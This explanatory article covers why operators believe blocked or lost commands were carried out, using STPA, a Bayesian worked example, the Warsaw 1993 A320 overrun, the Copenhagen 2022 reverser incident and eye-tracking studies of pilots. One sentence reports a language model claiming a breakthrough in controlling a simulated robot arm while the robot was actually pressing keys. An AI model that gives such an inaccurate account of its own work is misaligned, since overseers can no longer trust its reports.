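# Unexecuted commands: why operators believe a blocked command was carried out

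## How a command changes what the operator believes

An unexecuted command is one that a person gives to a machine and the machine does not carry out. The person may give it through a lever, a touchscreen or a typed sentence, and it may fail because a safety rule blocks it, a cable has broken or the receiving computer has just restarted. Usually the person notices and tries again. Accidents can happen when the person instead carries on as though the command had worked, as an operator of a US Air Force system did after sending a command to open a relief valve that stayed shut. Such accidents have occurred in aircraft, power stations, railways and hospitals.

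Engineers describe the situation with a control loop. An operator sends commands to a machine, the machine acts on whatever it controls, and feedback returns to the operator through gauges, lights, sounds or the feel of the controls. The operator uses this feedback to update their beliefs about the machine's present state and behaviour, and chooses the next command based on those beliefs. Safety engineers call these beliefs the operator's process model. The model can be very small, but a single error in it can make an otherwise sensible command dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of someone who believes that a car is in Park when it is in Reverse.

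STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method for finding out how a system could do harm before it does any. Older methods mostly focus on which components might fail and how likely each failure is. An STPA analyst draws the system's control loops, works out which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, and then looks for reasons why an operator or a computer might give a dangerous command and why a good command might not take effect. The second problem can lead to the first, because an operator who wrongly believes that a command took effect will choose the next one based on that belief. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a command arrow in their diagrams means only that the design will include some way of sending the command, not that the command will be carried out.

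### From the button to the effect

An operator in a plant wants to let pressure out of a tank and presses a button to open a relief valve. The command has to get through five stages.

| Stage | What can stop the command | What the operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The finger misses, or the switch is dead | The button moves or clicks |
| Received | A broken wire, a lost radio message | A light that comes on when the signal arrives |
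| Accepted | A safety rule whose conditions do not hold, a conflicting command with higher priority | An error message, if the designers wrote one |
| Acted on | A motor without power, a jammed valve | A reading from a sensor on the valve itself |
| Effect achieved | A blocked pipe behind the open valve | A falling pressure gauge |

Execution covers the last two stages, in which the machine acts on the command and the intended change in the world follows. The first three stages can all succeed even if the valve stays shut.

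People rarely measure these stages separately, but *ROSWORLD* (2026) does so for language models that control a simulated robot using a keyboard and mouse. The most common failure came at the first stage, when the model tried to press a key but the keyboard registered nothing. This happened in 27–32% of attempts by GPT models and 40–70% of attempts by the others. In a further 5–15% of attempts, the model pressed the right key but did not get the expected effect, because the application was not in the state the model had assumed. In one run, the model reported a breakthrough in controlling the robot's arm while the robot's forearm pressed keys 35 times.

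Leveson and Thomas describe three ways a command can go unexecuted. A command sent by the controller may never reach the actuator, which is the motor, valve or other part that does the physical work. It may reach the actuator but get no response, or the actuator may respond but its action may never reach the process it is meant to affect. The causes they list include lost or delayed transmission, messages that arrive out of order, loss of power, wrong configuration, conflicting commands from another controller and a faulty priority scheme. They do not list refusal separately, but an appendix passage on human operators notes that automation may block and ignore a command that its logic classifies as unsafe or impossible at that moment.

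A more recent STPA work, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), distinguishes more sharply between a sound command that does not arrive as sent and one that arrives intact but that the recipient does not follow. In Harrington's example, the US Food and Drug Administration orders an audit of a manufacturer. The audit may never take place, or it may take place and the manufacturer may keep making unsafe devices. Someone at the top who looks only at the devices cannot tell these cases apart, although they need different remedies.

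### Refused, lost and delayed commands

A refused command is one that the machine received but did not carry out because, under its rules, the command was unsafe, impossible or invalid. The rule is often an interlock, also called inhibit logic in aviation, which blocks a command unless stated conditions hold. A refusal is silent when the machine gives the operator no specific message or signal about it. A lost command is one that the machine had accepted, or that was already in force, but that a fault, a missing route or a reset left without effect.

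A silent refusal and a lost command can look identical to the operator. In a refusal, the control logic tested a condition and the test failed, so the designers could add a message at that point. A lost command may offer no such point. If the wire between the console and the valve is broken, the software at the valve never receives the command and cannot report the loss, so only a check on the result will reveal it.

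A blocked command can also remain active and execute later. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a test on a B-1A bomber in which an engineer in the cockpit gave the command to close the weapons-bay door. A mechanic working on the door had set a mechanical inhibit on it, so the door did not move, but the command stayed active. Several hours later, when the maintenance was finished and the inhibit was removed, the door closed and killed the mechanic. In the meantime, the engineer would have been wrong to believe either that the door had closed or that the command had failed. Leveson recommends giving commands an expiry time, so that a command lapses if the machine cannot execute it promptly.

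Even in a healthy system, a command takes some time to have an effect, which makes the absence of a response harder to interpret. Harrington describes a controller who sees no effect, concludes that a colleague has not yet acted, and gives the command a second time, when the first is merely slow. The feedback shows whether the effect has arrived, but not whether anyone has already given the command.

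### Command echo and state feedback

A command echo shows what the operator ordered, whether or not it happened. State feedback comes from measuring what happened. In the valve example, the click of the button and the light for the arriving signal are command echoes. The sensor on the valve and the pressure gauge both give state feedback, but they measure different things, so the sensor can show that the valve is open even when the pipe is blocked.

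Leveson describes an explosion in a US Air Force system that this difference helped cause. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and the valve failed to open, but both the position light and the "open" light came on at the control board. Believing the primary valve was open, the operator did not open the secondary valve, which was there for this kind of failure, and the pressure rose until the system exploded. Investigators later found that the light circuit responded to the presence of a signal at the valve, not to the valve's position. An extensive safety analysis had included a low probability of both relief valves failing together, but no estimate of the chance that a misleading light would keep the operator from trying the second one.

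An operator can watch such a light for years without learning whether it shows the command or the valve's state, because the two agree whenever the valve works. Harrington's catalogue includes a general form of this error, in which the controller takes an input as a direct indication of the system's status when it measures something else that does not always match that status.

### Two sources of belief

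An operator's belief that a valve is open can come from feedback or from the operator's own action. Leveson and Thomas define feedback broadly, including displays, messages from other people, the view out of the window, the movement of the controls under the hand, and in some plants a walk to the valve to watch it turn. They also write that someone who gives the command "Do X" is likely to assume that the machine has done X and to update their mental model unconsciously. If the machine blocked the command, the mental model is now wrong, even if every reading was correct.

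Software can have the same flaw. A flight control computer that commands the elevator (the hinged tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down) to move a certain number of degrees may then calculate as if it had moved exactly that far. Leveson and Thomas say that a common flaw in control algorithms is to assume that earlier control actions were executed properly, especially when no feedback indicates success. In one of their examples, an automatic brake controller withholds braking because it wrongly treats an earlier brake command as successful. Engineers can check a program for this assumption, but Leveson and Thomas point out that it is harder to rule out in people.

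One reason may be that operators don't keep track of where a belief came from. Harrington, drawing on the human-factors literature, reports that people have difficulty telling assumptions from known facts in their own mental models. An operator who has only pressed the button may think the valve is open, just as one who has read the gauge may.

Leveson and Thomas wrote the handbook as a practical guide and deliberately left out references to other work, so the "Do X" passage presents unconscious updating as their judgement as experienced analysts, without an experiment behind it. The accidents fit that judgement well, but they include only occasions when the operator's assumption failed, so they can't show how often it was correct.

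### A worked belief update

Some arithmetic helps to show when the assumption is a good one. Suppose the operator presses the button, looks for the expected sign (the falling gauge, say) and sees none. How confident should the operator still be that the machine executed the command? Three quantities matter:

- e is the chance that a command of this kind is executed
- m is the chance of missing the sign although the machine did execute the command
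- n is the chance of seeing no sign when it did not

By Bayes' rule, which gives the weight a belief should have after new evidence, the belief in execution is now

em / (em + (1 − e)n).

For illustration, let e be 0.99, m 0.05 and n 0.98; these values are not measurements. Out of 10,000 commands, the machine executes 9,900, and the operator misses the sign for 495 of those. The machine fails to execute the other 100, and 98 of those produce no sign. The operator therefore sees no sign 593 times, and the valve opened in 495 of those cases, so an operator who assumes it opened and carries on is right 83% of the time.

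If e is 0.5, as it might be where an interlock often acts, and the other values stay the same, the belief falls to 5%. In both cases, the missing sign divides the odds on execution by about 20, from 99 to 1 down to roughly 5 to 1 in the first case, and from even odds down to about 1 to 20 in the second. With these values of m and n, an operator who looked and saw nothing should still bet that the command worked only if e is above about 0.95.

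The value m = 0.05 assumes an alert person with a good display. If the gauge is slow, or the operator glances at it too early, m may be more like 0.5, and then the belief with e = 0.99 drops only to 98%. With m = 0.05, two independent looks without a sign would bring the 99% down to about 20%, but independence is a strong assumption. *Designing Interfaces for Human-Computer Communication* (2023) lists reasons why people do not notice feedback that was delivered, including information placed too far from where they are looking, colours they cannot distinguish, and sound from a muted device. Any of these would make the operator likely to miss the sign on the second look as well as the first.

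A command echo comes on whether or not the valve opens, so seeing it should not change the operator's belief that the command was executed. An operator who starts at 50% (e = 0.5) should stay there. But an operator who mistakes the echo for state feedback, and assumes it would come on for 95% of executed commands and only 2% of the others, ends up 98% sure.

Where there is no feedback, the operator sees nothing whether or not the command was carried out, so m and n are both 1 and the formula returns e unchanged. The operator then has only general experience of the machine to go on, which is why Leveson and Thomas single out this situation.

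An interlock blocks commands only under certain conditions, so the assumption that a command was carried out is reasonable in nearly all situations but often wrong in a few. If all 100 failures among the 10,000 commands fall within 200 occasions when some unusual condition holds, e is still 0.99 over the whole record but only 0.5 on those occasions. An operator who applies the overall average there and sees no sign that the command was carried out will be 83% confident that it was, when the correct figure is 5%.

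Leveson and Thomas recount a Tupolev airliner's 2012 landing in Moscow that closely fits this description. The touchdown was soft and a little late, there was a crosswind, and the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots had learned their value of e on ordinary landings, so they expected the reversers to deploy as usual. Short of runway, they commanded high engine power to stop sooner, but with the reversers stowed, the power drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports a purer case of clustering in a test of drones commanded by language models. The safeguards blocked all 62 attempts to cross a geofence, a software boundary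 on where the drone may fly, so e was zero for that kind of command.

### Operators who never ask

Operators may not reason in the way described above, by looking for a sign that the command worked, noticing that it is missing and weighing what that means. If their mental model updates unconsciously when they give the command, they may never ask whether it worked. In that case, a formula for answering that question would not describe how they form their belief.

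Leveson observes that an automatic controller can easily detect that something has not happened, by using a timer, but people find this very difficult because they do not usually notice when a signal is absent. She cites Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed at Amsterdam in 2009 after its pilots did not notice that a critical mode change had not happened.

The mathematics can also cover an operator who does not look. *Attention when you need* (2025) models an agent that cannot see the state of the world directly and whose observations depend on a separate decision to attend. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, gives the rule for updating a belief without an observation. An episode in which the robot had no opportunity to observe a place multiplies the odds by exactly one, and the robot must not treat "did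 not look" as "looked and found nothing". An operator who never glances at the gauge is in the same position, so the belief stays where the command put it instead of falling from 99% to 83%, or from 50% to 5%.

Most real operators presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they look one time in five, and we know only that no sign registered. If the earlier values still apply when they do look, m rises to 0.81 and n to 0.996. With e at 0.5, the absence of a sign should then lower the belief in execution only to 45%, compared with 5% for someone who had certainly looked.

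The objection therefore doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does change where the failure occurs. Knowing when the interlock acts would help an operator who looks but reasons from the wrong value of e, and so would a clearer gauge. Neither does much for an operator who doesn't look. That person needs a signal they can notice without checking, such as a tone or a shake of the control column, triggered by the refusal rather than by the command. Not looking isn't obviously careless, because checking every command that works 99 times in 100 would use up attention the operator needs elsewhere. Only recording where operators' eyes go after they press the button can settle how often they look.

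## Why machines refuse commands without saying so: the Warsaw landing of 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. Four seconds after the right main wheels touched the runway, the pilot selected full reverse thrust, but the aircraft's control logic blocked the command for the next five seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an embankment and burned. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. The official Polish accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the landing second by second.

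### How the A320 established that it had landed

A thrust reverser that opens in flight can make an airliner hard to control, so the A320 has an interlock that keeps the reversers shut until the aircraft is on the ground. In 1993 the interlock detected this indirectly, through the shock absorbers of the main landing gear, which shorten under load. The reversers could open only when the shock absorbers on both sides had shortened, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing after touchdown to destroy its lift, could deploy under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

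The wheel brakes were subject to a separate rule based on wheel speed, but the report is inconsistent about the threshold. Its description of the system gives 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, while its account of the landing gives 72 knots.

Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots flew the approach fast. At a height of 50 feet, just past the start of the runway, they were flying nearly 30 knots above the normal 130. They touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked right to counter a crosswind, which brought the right wheels down first.

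| Seconds after first contact | Distance from runway threshold | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main gear registers the ground |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose gear registers the ground |
| 4 | 1,112 m | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers the ground; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully up |
| 12 | 1,756 m | Reversers begin to move |
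| about 13 | about 1,830 m | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | End of runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | Embankment |

The left strut took so long to compress because the wings were still producing lift. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots, roughly the speed when the nosewheel touched, the wings carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight and the wheels only 9.3. The two struts together needed about 12.6 tonnes, which they would get only once the speed had dropped to about 143 knots. By this estimate, even a landing with level wings would have meant a wait of about four seconds. The spoilers are designed to reduce lift and put weight on the wheels, but the interlock kept them retracted until the wheels were already carrying enough weight.

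The alternative condition for the spoilers didn't help either. Leyman blames aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides on a layer of water and barely turns, but he gives the rule as one main wheel on the ground plus 72 knots of wheel speed. The official version of the rule required the wheels on both sides to be turning, and the left ones were not firmly down, so the condition would probably have failed on a drier runway too.

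### What the crew could see

The flying pilot tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, noticed within seconds that they did nothing, and called on the other pilot to help. He did not know why the brakes were not responding. According to the investigators, the bounce of the right gear had given the crew the false impression that both sides were down, while the logic still classed the aircraft as airborne. The report mentions no message that would have corrected this impression, and the crew had no means of overriding the interlock.

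EASA's *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), a notice from the European aviation regulator, has pilots check after touchdown that one display page shows the spoilers extended and another shows a green REV, and feel for the deceleration. These checks provide good state feedback. But a blocked command appears on those pages only as a symbol that has not changed, and Leveson found people very poor at noticing this kind of missing change.

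The refusal's effect on the accident is less certain than the usual retelling suggests. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m from the threshold to stop in the actual conditions. Without the delay to the spoilers and brakes, it would have needed 2,745 m, slightly less than the runway's length, which he gives as 2,830 m and the investigators as 2,800 m. He uses a lower figure of 2,510 m in his discussion, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. If the crew had stayed within Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind, the aircraft would have needed 2,225 m, because at the lower speed it would also have compressed its landing gear struts at once. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the interlock limited the crew's use of the brakes. They still asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

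### Six grounds for refusal

*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) gives two older names for a pilot's action that has no effect on the system, "operator authority limits" and "inhibited behaviour". Each name covers rules that test different things. An operator would want to know which rule applies, because some refusals end on their own after a moment and others last until the operator changes the command.

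| Ground for refusal | Condition the machine tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in this state | Is the machine in a state where the action does no harm? | Reverse thrust at Warsaw before both struts had shortened |
| Outside a limit | Would the command take some quantity past its permitted value? | An autopilot set to level flight climbs instead, because the speed is within 5 knots of the maximum |
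| Physically impossible | Does the machine have the reach, power or material? | A robot arm one metre long receives a target two metres away |
| Invalid or implausible input | Do the entries make sense, singly and together? | A pilot sets a target altitude above the aircraft and a rate of descent; the autopilot levels off |
| Overruled by another controller | Does a controller with higher priority command the opposite? | Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the nose down while the pilot pulls up |
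| Too late | Has the state in which the command counts already ended? | An engine computer gets the order to close a reverser just after the aircraft has bounced |

Both autopilot examples come from a system that Pizziol and colleagues designed for a flight simulator, borrowing from several real systems. In both, the autopilot does something other than what the pilot ordered. This may distort the pilot's understanding of the system more than doing nothing would, because a pilot who wants a response sees one and can mistake it for the one they ordered.

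One refused command can also cause another to be refused. On the A320, the ground spoilers stay down if either thrust lever is above idle, and automatic braking starts only after the spoilers deploy, so one misplaced lever disables both. EASA lists spoilers that failed to deploy for this reason as a contributory factor in a number of overruns. A pilot trying to find out why the automatic brakes are off has to trace the cause through two rules to a lever that seems unrelated to braking.

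### Correct by the rule, wrong in the world

The investigators found the aircraft at Warsaw serviceable, and its sensors had correctly detected that the left strut had not shortened. The error was to infer from this that the aircraft was flying. Operators make such inferences too, as Harrington noted, but here the designers had built the inference into the logic. It held on ordinary landings but failed on a fast one with a wing low.

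The opposite error occurred on an A320 at Copenhagen on 8 April 2022. The Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024) covers the event, and Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop* evidently describes the same flight without naming it. The crew landed in a gusting wind and selected full reverse. The reversers had begun to open when the crew changed their minds and pushed the thrust levers forward for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

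Each engine of that type has its own computer, which checks whether the aircraft is on the ground as the lever leaves the reverse position. If the result is "ground", the computer keeps commanding the reverser to close until the doors shut. If the result is "flight", it sends no command. The left landing gear was bouncing at that moment, and the timing of the two sides differed very slightly. The right engine's computer registered "ground", closed its reverser and let the engine run up to full power. The left engine's computer registered "flight", so its reverser stayed open and a separate protection held the engine at idle.

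The aircraft veered left across the runway edge and climbed away on a track about 20 degrees off the runway heading. The crew shut down the left engine and landed safely on a second approach.

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) uses the 737 MAX crashes as an example of a faulty sensor, which activated software that pushed the aircraft into a dive and kept the pilot from pulling up. Replacing the sensor fixes that kind of error, but it would not have helped at Warsaw, where the aircraft needed a better test of whether it had landed. Leyman points to the rule on the larger A330 and A340, which accepts one main gear plus the nose gear as evidence of landing. That rule would have unlocked the Warsaw aircraft's spoilers and reversers six seconds earlier.

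A looser rule will also treat some aircraft as landed when they are only skipping along the runway and may fly again. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus chose a compromise, new logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leaves enough to abandon the landing.

### Where the message goes missing

Rules like these explain why a machine blocks a command, but not why the operator gets no message about it. Designers could write a message for each rule, but there are several ordinary reasons why they don't.

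Designers may expect that no one will give the command in that state. The A320 landing procedure requires a full stop once the crew has selected reverse thrust, so pilots should never command half-open reversers to close for another takeoff. Both Copenhagen pilots knew the rule, but the trade news site FlightGlobal reports that Danish investigators found each was "convinced" that go-around thrust would close the reversers. When Airbus analysed 3.4 million flights by 31 operators, it found the equivalent of one go-around a month with the reversers already selected.

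Airbus doesn't say that this expectation is why the engine computer didn't report that it had blocked the command. The display kept showing that the left reverser was not shut, and an alert followed once the wheels had left the ground. From these signs the crew could learn the reverser's position, but not that the computer had received a command to close it and would not carry it out. Airbus has since planned new engine software that would close the reversers in this situation, with a target of 2025 for one engine series.

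In other machines, the part that blocks a command is not connected to a display. A pin that a mechanic puts in a door mechanism can block the door without sending a signal to the cockpit, and a relay can hold a circuit open in the same way. When several systems react to one mistake, the operator may be alerted only by the one that has a message. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes A320 accidents in which the crew selected reverse on only one engine. The most recent killed 199 people. In these accidents, the automatic thrust control disconnected and an amber message showed that the thrust was locked. The ground spoilers did not deploy and the automatic brakes did not activate, but the message covered neither problem.

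Designers also hold messages back on purpose when the operator is busy. The simulator autopilot of Pizziol and colleagues disconnects itself if the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, and so stops carrying out the pilot's standing order. A loud warning normally signals a disconnection, but the overspeed alarm has priority and two sounds cannot play at once. The disconnection warning therefore stays off, and the pilot has to notice that a small "AP" has vanished from the display.

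The best explanation for the lack of a warning at Warsaw is that blocking the command counts as normal operation. On every A320 landing, the reversers cannot deploy until the struts compress, but the delay is usually too short for a pilot to notice. An engineer deciding which faults to announce would not list this delay, because no component failed during the nine seconds.

### The argument for keeping quiet

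There is a serious argument for refusing commands silently. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots select reverse a moment before both struts have shortened on one landing in 20. Over the 3.4 million flights in the Airbus study, a notice for each refusal would appear 170,000 times, nearly always about a delay that was over before anyone had finished reading. Pilots would learn to ignore the notice, even on the rare landing when they were in real trouble.

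A message would also come at a bad time. The Warsaw crew had 34 seconds between first contact and the embankment, and the Copenhagen crew were fighting a swerve with the wing tip and tail close to the ground. Reading a message would take attention they needed for steering, and they might not even notice it. Pizziol and colleagues assume, based on earlier simulator work, that people in a conflict with automation focus on resolving it and neglect their monitoring, including alarms. They also cite evidence that crews persist in such conflicts while alarms are sounding. If so, another alarm would add noise and help little.

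Their own experiment supports this defence less than it might seem to. They put ten general aviation pilots through three conflicts with the autopilot. Eight failed to notice the first, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the third, but only one said he understood what the autopilot was doing. These pilots' problem was mostly too little explanation, though the study involved only ten pilots and one invented autopilot, and it measured conflicts, not refusal notices.

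The better reply is that a refusal notice has a different trigger from most alarms. A general alarm starts when some quantity crosses a threshold, whether or not anyone is paying attention to it. A refusal notice starts only when the machine has just blocked an operator's command, so it reaches someone who is already waiting for that command to take effect. Airbus found about one forbidden go-around a month across a large fleet, so no pilot would see a notice about it often enough to grow tired of it.

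Showing the notice only after a refusal had lasted two seconds would prevent most of the 170,000 notices, because ordinary landings would produce almost none. At Warsaw it would have appeared six seconds after first contact, three seconds before the left gear registered, with about 1,500 m of runway left. The investigators thought that a go-around was justified and still feasible at that stage, and that the crew tried to brake instead because they believed both wheels were down. A notice that the left gear was not down would have contradicted that belief.

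The reply doesn't hold for machines that routinely block commands as part of their normal operation. An anti-skid system, for example, repeatedly releases the brakes while the pilot keeps pressing the pedals, and a notice for each release would be useless. Delaying the notice wouldn't help, because the releases never stop for long.

Refusals that are rare over a whole year can still come at very bad times. An interlock acts in unusual states, which also set off other alarms. When excessive speed disconnects the simulator autopilot, the overspeed alarm has to sound through the loudspeaker at the same moment. Designers then have to decide which alert takes priority, and it may be right to put the overspeed alarm ahead of the notice of refusal.

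A notice would also repeat any error behind the refusal. At Warsaw, it would have told the pilots something true and useful about the left strut. On an aircraft with a faulty sensor, it would give the pilot a false reason for the refusal, worded just as confidently. That could still help a pilot who can see from the window that the reason is false, but not a pilot in cloud.

The operator also needs a way to respond to a blocked command. The Warsaw crew could not override the interlock, and levelling the wings would have gained them a few seconds at most. Their one real alternative was to go around, which the current Airbus procedure forbids once the pilot has selected reverse thrust, because of the danger seen at Copenhagen. The Warsaw reversers had not yet opened, so an immediate go-around would have avoided that danger, but a crew could know this only if the notice showed that the reversers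 were still shut.

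## Do operators check that a command took effect? Simulator and eye-tracking studies

An airline pilot can check whether the autopilot accepted a mode selection by reading the mode annunciations, short text labels at the top of the main flight display that name the active modes. The panel with the buttons is less reliable for this because it mostly shows what the pilot selected. In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, a pilot admits to not always looking at the annunciations. When told to climb, this pilot sometimes pushes a knob when it should be pulled, and about thirty seconds later wonders why the aircraft isn't climbing. Pushing the knob is a command for the flight computer to manage the climb, which it does only while it is also managing the route. If the pilot is steering by a selected heading, the autopilot silently rejects the command. Nobody would have investigated this on an ordinary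 flight.

Eye trackers record where a person looks, so researchers can use them in a simulator to measure how often pilots check the display that shows whether a command took effect after they give it.

### Twenty pilots between San Francisco and Los Angeles

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the central experiment in 2007. Mumaw, then working at Boeing, had described its design in *What's it doing now?* (2000). Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. The researchers divided the cockpit into areas, with separate ones for the pitch, roll and thrust annunciations, and recorded which area the pilot was looking at, so they could see where the pilot looked after a particular event, including the pilot's own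 actions. After the flight, the pilots took a test on how the automation works.

Sarter (2024) reviews many of the results for the FAA in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciations. Their glances there lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves.

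On three occasions, the experimenters displayed an annunciation that made no sense at that point in the flight, without changing what the aircraft did. Each time, 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it. Only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong.

In another event, the pilots entered a new cruise altitude and the command worked, but the automation also switched to a mode that would keep the aircraft level past the point where its programmed descent should begin. The pilot had to take an extra step to restore the descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in place in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the annunciation for the wrong mode but did not act on it. Many of those who missed the descent expressed surprise that the aircraft had stayed level, because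 they were still relying on the programmed descent that their new altitude entry had overridden.

Four of the 20 succeeded, but the sample is small, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Even 42% is low for people who flew no other type of aircraft.

### Four mode changes in ten

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) measured more directly how often pilots look at the mode annunciation after a change. Twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a motion simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The modes changed 418 times across the flights, 247 times because a pilot had selected something and 171 times because the automation switched by itself. Pilots looked at the new annunciation within 10 seconds in 47% of cases, between 10 and 20 seconds in 13%, and never in the remaining 40%.

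The researchers found no significant difference between how pilots checked their own selections and how they checked changes that the automation made. If the 40% applies equally to both, about 100 of the 247 changes that pilots caused went unchecked. Nearly all of those commands presumably worked, so the figure describes how people check when they have no reason to suspect a problem. An operator whose command a machine has silently refused also has no reason to suspect one.

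The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a similar figure from Boeing research, in which 30–40% of mode changes went undetected, even though a green box appears for a while around each new annunciation. Boeing also took part in the 2007 experiment, so the two sources may overlap.

Dill and Young (2015) recorded much more frequent looks. Ten airline crews flew approaches in a NASA simulator, with added problems such as bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances. The flying pilot looked at the annunciations once every 9.5 seconds on average, and the monitoring pilot once every 4.1 seconds. If the flying pilot's looks came at random moments, about 12% of mode changes would go unseen for 20 seconds. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, the flying pilot failed to check 44% of mode changes. Pilots probably look more often during an approach with problems than during an hour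 of routine flight, so neither figure works as a general rate of checking.

An airliner has two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. Björklund and colleagues found that the flying pilot checked 56% of mode changes and the other pilot 65%. Both would miss about 15% of changes if they checked independently, but 35% if their misses overlapped completely, which is only nine points below the flying pilot's 44%. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that pilots check independently. Jarvis recorded eye movements in 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the flying pilots reduced their mean time on the main flight reference from 213 seconds to 48, the monitoring pilots reduced theirs from 58 to 40, and both turned to the navigation display. Jarvis suggests that this parallel monitoring may be the real cause of some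 accidents attributed to inadequate monitoring.

Some airlines try to force the check by having pilots read each mode change aloud. Björklund and colleagues also recorded these call-outs and found that crews seldom followed the procedure. The FAA (2016) reports that research is mixed on whether call-outs help. Operators told an FAA working group that announcing every change burdened crews, and that crews missed call-outs when they were busy. Observers also saw crews omit them on purpose. Crews are most likely to skip the check when they are busy, which is also when failing to notice a refused command might do the most harm.

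### Watching the aircraft instead

Pilots have a reasonable argument for ignoring the annunciations. An annunciation shows which mode is active, but the altimeter shows whether the aircraft is climbing as the pilot wanted. Of the five stages of a command, the annunciation confirms acceptance and the altimeter confirms the effect. In an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that the pilot flying looked at the annunciations only 4.7% of the time. Most looks at the main flight display were at the altimeter, the artificial horizon and the airspeed scale. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five pilots six times during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and engine power quite accurately. They could say that some mode was on, but often not which one.

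This defence also applies to the three false annunciations in the 2007 experiment. The aircraft was flying correctly each time, so a pilot who trusted the altimeter over the annunciation came to no harm.

But the defence works only if pilots notice when the aircraft does something they did not order. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 2007) tested this with 12 active airline pilots, who flew landing approaches by commanding an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter instead triggered a mode that controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft sank rapidly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off the path, although they had both a head-up display and the normal instruments in front of them. Perhaps they were satisfied because the aircraft was descending, as they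 had ordered.

Pizziol and colleagues gave their ten light-aircraft pilots a better chance. They told the pilots the purpose of the experiment, made them recite the autopilot's rules until they got them right at least twice, and had them practise recovering from all three traps. In the first trap, the aircraft climbed without being told to after a command to level off. One pilot avoided it in the test by slowing down. Most of the others missed it (eight according to the paper's discussion, seven according to its results table), although they had practised it that day. They said afterwards that they had been concentrating on entering the controller's instructions.

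Silva and Hansman (2015) analysed accidents and incidents involving the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, in which the crew's beliefs about the aircraft did not match its actual state, a mismatch they call divergence. In one case, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. The flying pilot had selected a mode for changing altitude and then pulled the thrust levers back to idle by hand. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controlled the airspeed. The pilot expected it to maintain the speed, and the aircraft slowed far below its approach speed before the crew reacted.

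The annunciation and the airspeed indicator were both correct. The accident record doesn't show how long the pilots looked at either of them, because investigators have to reconstruct what pilots believed from voice recordings, control movements and interviews. Simulator studies can fill this gap, but they introduce a bias. Pilots in a simulator know that researchers are watching and probably expect trouble, which should make them more alert than on a routine flight, although they also know that their lives aren't at risk.

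### Seeing without understanding

Nine pilots in the 2007 experiment looked at the wrong mode and did not change it, so looking at a display does not prove that the operator's model has changed. Mumaw and Billman say a pilot may look straight at the display while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated radio message. A pilot may also glance at an instrument to confirm a setting and see the setting they expect. Mumaw and Billman say this happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, when the crew checked the flaps before take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong. Eye trackers can also miss things that pilots do notice, because a pilot can see a moving scale from the corner of the eye without looking at it.

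The length of a glance gives some indication of what a pilot took in. In the experiment by Diez and colleagues, pilots tended to look 0.2–0.3 seconds longer at readings they later recalled correctly. Pilots in the 2007 study glanced more briefly at the annunciations than at other instruments. Sarter suggests this may be because the labels are easy to read or because pilots rely on the other instruments to follow what the automation is doing. Some researchers hope to distinguish looking from seeing by measuring microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements during a steady look, but the method requires a tracker that samples about 1,200 times a second and still needs validation.

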